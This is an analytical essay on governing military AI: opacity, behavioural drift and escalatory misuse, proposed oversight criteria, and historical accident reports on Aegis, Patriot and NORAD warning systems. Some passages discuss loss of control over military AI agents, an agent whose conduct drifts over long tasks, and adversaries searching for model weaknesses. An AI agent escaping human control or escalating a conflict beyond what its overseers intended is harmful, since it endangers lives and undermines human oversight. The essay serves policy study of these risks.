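# Opacity, behavioural drift and escalatory misuse in military AI, and the policy tools proposed for them

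## Military AI and when its failures concern governance

Military AI means machine-learned systems that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence or command. Automated weapons are much older than the term. Naval mines explode with no operator present, and heat-seeking missiles steer themselves. Designers write the rules for conventional automation and can read them afterwards. The newer systems instead acquire their behaviour through training, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the data closely enough. This leaves no list of rules for an engineer to look up.

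GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international expert commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, traces most of today's difficulties to systems trained on data and to the way people understand and work with them. Armed forces also use AI for recruitment and paperwork, where errors can be serious but rarely affect the use of force.

### What learned systems do

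Loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target, illustrate the difference. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals, so its designers could state in advance that it would attack sources of a certain kind of radar emission. The Russian Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based targeting (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). When a learned system picks a vehicle out of a camera image, it doesn't use a written description of what a vehicle looks like. It uses parameters that reflect whatever images the developers happened to collect.

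The autonomy of such weapons is less certain than their reputation suggests. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes terminal guidance, which steers a weapon during the last stretch of flight, from the choice of what to attack. It adds that by the end of 2025 there were still no weapons that could find, rank and chase several kinds of target without human action.

In target identification, the learned system labels objects but does not carry out the attack. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that real battlefield data trains targeting models inside Delta, the country's command-and-control platform. In the most common form of training, people label images ("tank", "truck", "nothing"), the training procedure finds patterns that go with each label, and the model then labels new images. A conventional program would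 instead need a written test, such as a threshold for size and speed. A learned model can identify objects that nobody could describe in a formula, but GC REAIM points out that it learns correlations rather than causes. If most tanks in the training images stood beside trees, the presence of trees may make the model more likely to label an object "tank".

The third use is command advice. Defense Llama, a language model from the US company Scale AI, offers help with command, targeting and drafting reports; Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as demonstrated but not yet deployed. An officer describes a situation in plain language, and the model composes an answer from patterns in the text it was trained on. By contrast, when a conventional planning tool works out whether a convoy has enough fuel, staff can check the sum. Software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally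 decides is a decision-support system, however it was built. In 2025, GC REAIM knew of no fielded AI system in regular use at the highest level, where governments choose whether to begin or end a war, though it noted interest.

### The 2025 position paper

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of them at Harvard and one at the US Army War College, published their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that existing rules suit weapons whose software follows fixed instructions, and that regulation has not kept up with "opacity, drift, and escalatory misuse". They attribute part of the problem to the debate's focus on labels. A test of "full autonomy" leaves out most of the systems now in use, while critics say the definition in US submissions to the United Nations is broad enough to include naval mines. According to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on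 Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, many existing weapons fit several official US definitions, depending on the mode they are operating in.

The paper therefore proposes to look at how a system works. A military system would receive extra oversight if it met both of these criteria:

1. It needs machine learning in order to function, and the learning brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, drift after deployment or poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings.
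2. At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

The Harpy does not meet the first criterion, and recruitment software does not meet the second. A learned system that proposes targets meets both, even if an officer approves every strike. Including such systems is the proposal's main departure from the older debate about "killer robots". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern machine learning to more kinds of operation, since autonomous weapons themselves are not new.

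A weakness of the first criterion is that a reviewer must judge that a system poses AI-specific risks before the extra oversight that might reveal them has begun. The paper's diagram leaves out this half of the criterion and includes only whether the system needs machine learning to function. That version is easier to apply and would cover more systems.

The paper sets out the dangers in a table of five risks:

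| Risk | How it arises | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure in use | Weak validation and excessive trust in outputs hide errors | A targeting model trained in forests misidentifies desert vehicles; commanders defer to faulty planning advice |
| Opacity | Operators struggle to understand or audit a targeting system | Faulty sensors lead a system to select a lethal target, and the operator cannot override it in time |
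| Loss of research freedom | Secret funding and controls on dual-use work limit openness | A university laboratory comes under military classification rules |
| Diversion of AI expertise | Military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out | A defence-funded laboratory absorbs the work of university scientists |
| Arms races and instability | Wide access to these weapons makes risky escalation easier | A force deploys drone swarms without adequate tests or safeguards |

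Two of the five concern the health of AI research more than the conduct of war. Drift has no row of its own, although it comes up several times in the text. The paper uses the phrase "escalatory misuse" once, citing a news feature in *Nature*, and never defines it.

The table also does not document accidents. For the desert example, the paper cites a study of drivers and a doctored stop sign, along with a general article on AI errors. It calls the risks "already visible in deployed systems", but a few pages later it describes failures "already observed or anticipated", which is a much weaker claim. A companion list names 26 military systems, 14 of them deployed, but its caption covers any platform with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so a listed system may not use machine learning to choose targets. The paper makes a reasonable case for where to look for failures. Whether learned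 systems need their own category is a separate dispute, and many defence officials hold that existing policy already covers them.

### Opacity, behavioural drift and escalatory misuse

Opacity is the inability of operators, reviewers or investigators to establish why a system produced an output. Secrecy can look the same from outside, since armed forces classify much of their technology. An investigator with the right clearance can read classified files, but even with full access to a neural network, they would find millions or billions of parameters that do not directly show why it produced an output.

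The harm a failure causes depends on what the system is connected to. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) imagines an opaque object identifier that makes a mistake no one foresaw. If a person must decide what happens next, that person may still catch the error. If the identifier is instead part of a weapon that engages whatever it classifies as a threat, the error results in an attack. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes that uncertainty about how a weapon functions can also narrow its legally permissible uses.

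Behavioural drift is a change in a system's performance or conduct after approval. It has three possible origins:

- The world changes while the model stays the same. An enemy repaints its trucks, or the army moves the system from Europe to the tropics. The mismatch between the data that developers used for training or testing and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift.
- The model changes, because the supplier retrains it or replaces it with a new version.
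- A long-running task changes the conduct of a system whose parameters stay fixed, for example when a software agent accumulates instructions and earlier outputs over many hours and begins to act differently from the way it acted at the start.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "drift" more narrowly, for performance that degrades over time. The wider meaning matters for approval because an update might raise a model's average accuracy and also make it quicker to label a vehicle hostile. The reviewers who approved the old version never agreed to that change.

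Escalatory misuse can be defined as using or relying on a system in a way that widens or intensifies a conflict beyond what political leaders intended. The term covers two problems that should be kept separate. The first is the system's own output. In an example from the position paper, an armed patrol system on a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and either returns fire or recommends doing so. The second is a human choice. Suppose a headquarters has a tool that produces targets ten times faster than its analysts did, and commanders use it to strike ten times as many. The war would then have grown in a way the cabinet never approved, even if each target was correct and the tool worked exactly as its makers promised.

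The two cases need different remedies. Better testing may catch a system that misreads warning shots, but it will not restrain a commander who wants more targets, which requires orders, limits on authority and political supervision. Many cases fall between these, where a system recommends escalation and a person accepts the advice too readily. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it, can turn a bad recommendation into a bad decision while the formal chain of command stays intact.

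If leaders want a wider war and use AI to fight it, the result may be unlawful or disastrous, but it does not meet the definition of escalatory misuse, because the escalation is their policy.

### When a failure concerns governance

Every complex weapon fails sometimes, and most failures call for repair rather than new rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term "governance-relevant failure modes" without saying what makes a failure governance-relevant. A usable test is whether existing institutions can reliably detect the failure, explain it, assign responsibility for it and correct it. If they cannot reliably do all four, the failure concerns governance.

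If a conventional air-defence program shoots down a friendly aircraft because a speed threshold is too low, institutions have what they need to respond, however terrible the accident. The loss of the aircraft reveals the failure, engineers can find the threshold in the code, an inquiry can establish who set it, and the maker can change it.

Suppose a machine-learning model that identifies vehicles labels a civilian bus as a military truck, and an officer approves the strike. The mistake will be found only if someone later checks what the vehicle was, and a damage report that records "vehicle destroyed" will hide it. Investigators may recover the image and the label but not learn what in the image produced the label. Responsibility could lie with the officer, the commander who set the pace of approvals, the team that tested the model or the company that trained it. The usual fix is to retrain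 the model, but this can also change how it labels other vehicles, so it needs to be tested again.

Some of the four parts can be achieved without others. A court might hold the officer responsible without anyone ever explaining the label, and an army might withdraw a model that it cannot explain. The word "reliably" also matters, because one missed error is weak evidence against institutions that usually find such errors. A good reason to expect them to keep missing such errors is stronger evidence. Incentives particularly affect correction. An article in Lawfare argues that companies pay for their own failed AI tools, while taxpayers, rather than the body that bought it, bear the cost of a failed military project.

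### Standards of human involvement and policy tools

There are two competing standards for the part a person must play. The United States requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which developers and commanders satisfy largely through design, testing and training. Its main text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive doesn't ban any particular kind of weapon, though it is commonly believed to. It sets out when a system with a high degree of autonomy must pass an additional review, according to an analysis in Lawfare. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

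Many other states and most campaigners favour meaningful human control, under which a person must effectively control each use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the US directive does not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find both standards hard to apply. Supporters of meaningful control have no measure of "meaningful" when events move fast, and the American approach often does not specify how much judgment is enough. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen might satisfy the wording of either standard.

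Governments have six main kinds of tool:

- A prohibition rules out a use altogether, as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would.
- A test measures performance before approval, and revalidation repeats the test and the approval after the system or its conditions of use have changed.
- A legal review examines whether a state may lawfully use a new weapon; Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires one of the protocol's parties.
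- Record-keeping preserves inputs, outputs and human decisions so that investigators can reconstruct an event.
- Supplier terms are contract clauses, for example a duty to give notice before changing a model or to grant access after an accident.
- An agreement between states may be a binding treaty or a confidence-building measure, a step, often voluntary, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another.

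The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but disputes over what counts as such a weapon and what "meaningful human control" means have slowed the talks, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Its conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, though the parties agreed to keep talking. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

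## Accident reports on conventional automated weapons

Armed forces have investigated failures of automated weapons for decades, and their reports provide a baseline for judging claims about AI. If institutions already struggled to detect, explain, correct and assign responsibility for failures in software that engineers could read, some of the problems people now blame on learned systems predate those systems. The Aegis combat system, the Patriot air-defence system and the American missile-warning computers of around 1980 all ran on rules written by people. Their failures include rough counterparts of opacity, drift and escalation.

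### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense inquiry, reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's track and every button the operators pressed, which gave him an unusual advantage.

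The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. The ship's crew nevertheless reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and, in the last minute, said it was descending towards them.

Fogarty could largely explain the first mistake. Warships identify aircraft partly through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his equipment accepted IFF replies stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground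 could have answered the query and the operator would have read its code as the airliner's, although nobody identified such an aircraft.

The second mistake, the belief that the airliner was descending, was harder to explain. It was at about 12,950 feet and climbing when the missiles left the ship, yet several of the crew remembered 7,800 feet. The tapes show that the aircraft passed 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile struck. That may explain what one supervisor remembered, but not the reports of falling altitude before the launch. The operator who made those reports had a console showing that the aircraft was climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already believes. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the range, which was falling,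 and that others took it for altitude, but the inquiry never settled the question.

The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His large screens could not display altitude. The senior air-warfare officer could have checked it on his own console but passed on the shouted reports without looking. When another officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

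Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe had a stake in Fogarty's findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, they contradicted his first public account, in which he had described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor.

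### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes crew made an error even though their system had the correct information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews erred because they trusted incorrect information from their systems.

On 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and the absence of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met these criteria as it started its descent. The Tornado's IFF had failed,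 probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and much of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

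The two governments emphasized different causes. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the army used it.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The fullest public account of how this happened is in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led the army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone could check again before launch. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile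 track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, locked on to the F/A-18.

The precaution had created a new way to fire by accident. Each part followed its rules, but those rules let the software engage whenever a launcher was ready in automatic mode, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

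Other public accounts of this case are less detailed and do not fully agree. A press report in the AI Incident Database cites Central Command's summary that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the summary did not explain why. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT physicist Theodore Postol proposed an explanation, with a diagram of how two similar radars tracking one target can generate a ghost target. His explanation is compatible with Hawley's, but he was working without the data.

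The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so even a very rare misclassification could kill friendly crews. The two losses were a tiny fraction of the sorties but nearly one in five of Patriot's engagements, which Hawley puts at eleven. A test that measured only how often the system misidentified an aircraft would therefore have made it look much safer than a list of what it shot at.

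The board recommended more control by operators. On the Vincennes, though, people had plenty of control and used it to override accurate data.

### The clock at Dhahran

In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed in a way that resembles drift. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report requested by Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer converted time.

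The system's clock counted in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a missile's next position, the software converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, as one third is in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short, losing about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

At ten ticks a second, 100 hours contain 3,600,000 ticks:

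3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A third of a second matters because of what the software did with it. After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot calculated a "range gate", the patch of sky in which the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside. The gate's position error was roughly the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. The General Accounting Office calculated how both errors grew:

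| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The document's figures for the shift in metres imply that a Scud travels at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or nearer 1,700 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours and Patriot officials said the system lost a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent of the range gate. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, so reaching 50 per cent would take about 20 hours.

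This happened without any change to the program. Its designers had expected the system to operate in Europe as a mobile unit, tracking aircraft at up to about twice the speed of sound and moving on after a few hours. In the Gulf, the army kept it running beside an air base to defend against missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. The changed conditions of use and the much longer task resemble two of the origins of behavioural drift. Unlike the statistical drift of a trained model, however, the error grew linearly, and anyone with the code could calculate it.

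The army had most of this information in time to act on it. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released software that compensated for the timing error on 16 February. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery for that many hours. They had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although the calculation was simple. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

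The Israelis had noticed the fault because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The General Accounting Office established why the battery failed to track the Scud, but not that a correct clock would have saved the barracks, since an interceptor might still have failed to destroy the missile.

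### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

An older example of escalation comes from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD and other command centres in the United States showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the data coming directly from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no launches, and called off the alarm within minutes.

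On 3 June 1980 the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, began to show incoming missiles in numbers that changed without any pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers compared the displays with the sensors and found no attack. The fault returned on 6 June, and engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The broken chip turned some zeros into twos.

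NORAD afterwards built a separate facility for testing, changed the messages and added checks for corrupted data.

The human checks worked because officers could look at evidence that had not passed through the faulty part. They also had several minutes, and no direct military clash with the Soviet Union was under way to make an attack seem likely. Rogers had less time, was already in a firefight and had intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the IFF as a second source, but it was broken, and the lack of a reply looked like confirmation that the target was hostile. So human review of a machine's output adds little protection if all the evidence available to the reviewer depends on the same machine, or fails in a way that supports the machine's error.

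These alarms show how false output might drag leaders towards war, which is only half of escalatory misuse.

### The four-part test applied

| Case | Detect | Explain | Assign | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The ship reported a downed F-14; commanders then learned that an airliner was overdue | The false IFF reading largely; the false altitude reports not | Fogarty recommended no discipline; the defence secretary had one officer's letter of censure withdrawn | Proposals to display altitude and make the IFF zone follow the target |
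| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Mostly; the IFF fault only as the likeliest cause | Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules | British changes to IFF checks and airspace planning |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Hawley describes a false track; the public summary gave no reason | An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order | The Air Force took over authority to fire |
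| Dhahran, 1991 | Two weeks before the attack | Fully | The General Accounting Office named offices and decisions, no individual | A day late |
| Warnings, 1979–80 | Within minutes | Fully | To a testing practice and a component | Separate testing and message checks |

In the two cases with full explanations, engineers could trace the fault from the output back to a line of arithmetic, a test scenario or a chip. General Accounting Office staff could check the army's account of Dhahran independently by reading the relevant programs and repeating the key calculations. They could do this because the code was readable, but that did not ensure that anyone would read it before the attack.

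What investigators could not explain mostly lay outside the code. No one could look inside the Vincennes operator's mind to see why he reported a descent. Even where the mechanics were clear, responsibility was hard to assign because investigators usually found a chain of reasonable-looking decisions. Hawley, for example, thought the one reprimand in the table was unfair, since the officer had done what the army trained people to do and the evidence for stopping the engagement looked clear only in hindsight.

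Faults that lay in habits were the least well corrected. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the army was heading for trouble if it relied on Patriot's automatic mode. But the army came out of the 1991 war confident in the system, and then cut its crews' training and experience. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged in a July 2003 briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that he was right, but a senior technical specialist on the army's own investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The British board and the Defense Science Board also separately found that crews had learned to trust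 the system.

That is automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments, and it came from rules written by programmers. A formal requirement for human control did not prevent it. Patriot operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the term and that developers thought "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it.

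Systems that followed written rules still surprised their designers. Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything that looked like a warhead probably was one. Patriot worked in crowded lower airspace, where the same logic could not handle ambiguous tracks. Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. He thinks specialists can predict well what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often.

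Accident reports on conventional automated weapons complicate the case that learned systems need separate rules. They describe excessive trust, unforeseen interactions and use outside design conditions, so finding these problems in an AI system does not show that AI caused them. The reports also count against the view that existing institutions have such failures under control. Hawley reports that the army changed its training and added oversight after 2003, but that Patriot crews in later operational tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

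### Near misses and classified findings

An official inquiry normally begins because something has crashed or someone has died, so accident reports contain little information about how often crews nearly fired. Hawley mentions several "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991, but only as anecdotes. Even false alarms that set off a real response can be poorly recorded. In GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Pentagon historians examined reports of missiles fired at Dhahran on 18 January 1991 and found only one record from the time that correctly described those reports as erroneous.

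Sometimes a near miss becomes public because it happened alongside an accident. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, missed the other and targeted a third without firing, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. If both missiles had missed, the public might have learned much less about the incident. The Navy's summary, carried by Seawaves, attributes the misidentification to poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion across the strike group.

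Secrecy removes more of the evidence. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot report and classified the full version, and censors cut the rules of engagement from the Vincennes inquiry. Allies can also have trouble getting data. The Tornado inquiry was delayed partly by difficulty in obtaining American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

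Recent cases are at an even earlier stage. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). In its first statement on the F-16, the military blamed "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and did not say whether software had contributed.

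## Arguments that learned systems fail differently

Conventional automation also fails, so anyone who wants separate rules for learned systems must show more than that these systems fail. Simmons-Edler and colleagues claim that learned systems bring failure modes "not found in traditional automation". *The Controllability Trap* (2026) makes a stronger claim about military AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. It argues that each of their new capabilities brings a failure of control with "no analogue in traditional military automation". For example, it says that a drone flying between fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. That is true, but the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 also got a result he did not intend, even though the software followed its rules exactly.

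Learned systems differ in kind from conventional automation if some check that institutions use works on conventional automation, at least in principle, but has no equivalent for learned systems. The difference is one of degree if the same check still works but takes more effort or gives weaker evidence. The argument for a difference in kind has four premises: learned systems have no written rule to inspect, test results don't carry over to new conditions, every copy of a system has the same faults, and adversaries look for those faults.

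### No written rule to inspect

Written rules never guaranteed that anyone understood a program. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) explained why he had resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a nuclear missile shield. He wrote that in older kinds of engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few points and trust those in between. Software has an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in the input can make it follow a different path through the code. When a program also has to handle many events at once, in an unpredictable order, the result is a system "that nobody can understand completely".

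Readable code does help after an accident. General Accounting Office staff could trace the Dhahran failure to a single multiplication because each line of the program had a purpose that someone could state. An investigator can replay a neural network's calculation number by number, but no step corresponds to a rule such as "treat fast, descending objects as missiles", so the investigator can't compare the steps with the designers' intentions.

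The missing rule also affects testing before approval. Testers of conventional software often sort inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each class, especially near the edges. If the program labels everything faster than 300 metres per second a missile, tests at 299 and 301 check the boundary. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that this method works less well for language models and worse still for agents. In one scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester who sorts proposals by type might check only the harmless proposal.

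The first premise therefore establishes a difference in kind in explaining failures after they happen. The difference in predicting failures is one of degree, because Parnas's programmers could not reliably predict them either.

### Tests that do not carry over

If nobody can read the rule, trials have to supply the evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how many. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 need enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

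0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the rounded figure of 3,000 trials, and 4,600 for 99 per cent confidence. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials. These figures assume the system never fails during the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for tests in which some failures occur. For a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted 1 in 1,000, the formula implies roughly 7,700 random trials.

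No army will fire 3,000 interceptors to test an air-defence system, but an image model can process 3,000 labelled photographs in minutes. The results are good evidence only if the photographs resemble images from the next war. Ladkin insists that trial inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, and that testers must notice every failure.

A made-up case shows how much the first condition matters. A model mislabels one vehicle in 10,000 in forests and one in 20 in deserts. Tested only in forests, it has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. The army then deploys it somewhere a tenth of the vehicles stand in desert:

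0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The model now fails about once in 200 vehicles, five times the limit it seemed to have met. The test result was calculated correctly, but it applied to a different place.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that pass rates would be a suitable estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and testers sampled enough inputs, but that machine-learning models do not fail this way. Equal likelihood is not strictly necessary, because a truly random sample from the conditions of use works however the failures are spread. But testers cannot draw a random sample from a future war, and if failures cluster, their sample may miss the whole cluster.

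Ordinary software has the same problems. Ladkin describes an ordinary program whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already warned that testers could not use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. They also examined test data from a conventional command-and-control system. To reach an average of 289 units of running time between failures, its testers had to run it for about 22 times that long. To reach an average of 1,054, they had to run it for 70 times the new average, because the remaining faults rarely caused failures.

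Learned systems probably make this old problem worse. The army knew that Patriot's designers had expected short deployments in Europe, so someone could have checked that assumption against the Gulf deployment. A model may rely on any regularity in its training data, such as trees beside tanks, and its developers may not know which ones. If they don't, they can't say which changes in conditions would invalidate its test results.

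An agent that remembers earlier tasks doesn't meet another of Ladkin's conditions, that a system should start every trial from the same known state. Richard and colleagues write that testers may be dealing with a different test article from one week to the next, although nobody has declared a change. Their argument rests on a review of 240 published test practices and a dozen interviews, not on trials of agents. Ladkin himself thought that little safety-related software met the condition literally, so the second premise describes a difference of degree.

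### Shared faults and enemies who look for them

Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, whether programmers wrote it or a training procedure produced it, so learned systems are no different from conventional software in this respect. In 2007, for example, a software fault disrupted the navigation, fuel systems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

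Learned systems fail differently from people because copies of the same model make the same mistakes. If twenty analysts each have a one in ten chance of mistaking a decoy for a missile launcher, about two will make the mistake and the others can object. If twenty drones use the same model and it makes that mistake, all twenty will make it. People can also err together, as Patriot crews did when they had all learned to trust the same system, but their errors rarely coincide so completely. Weapons that different companies sell under different names could even share a fault if they use the same commercial model.

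Random tests can understate the danger of a fault because enemies don't choose inputs at random. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A test of 3,000 random trials would miss the fault more than 99 per cent of the time, but an enemy who found it could present that input repeatedly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that searching for such weaknesses in neural networks will become a permanent part of military strategy. Looking for weaknesses was already part of strategy for conventional systems. Parnas objected to the missile shield partly because the Soviet Union could change the characteristics of its warheads and decoys on the day of battle, after the programmers had built assumptions about them into the code.

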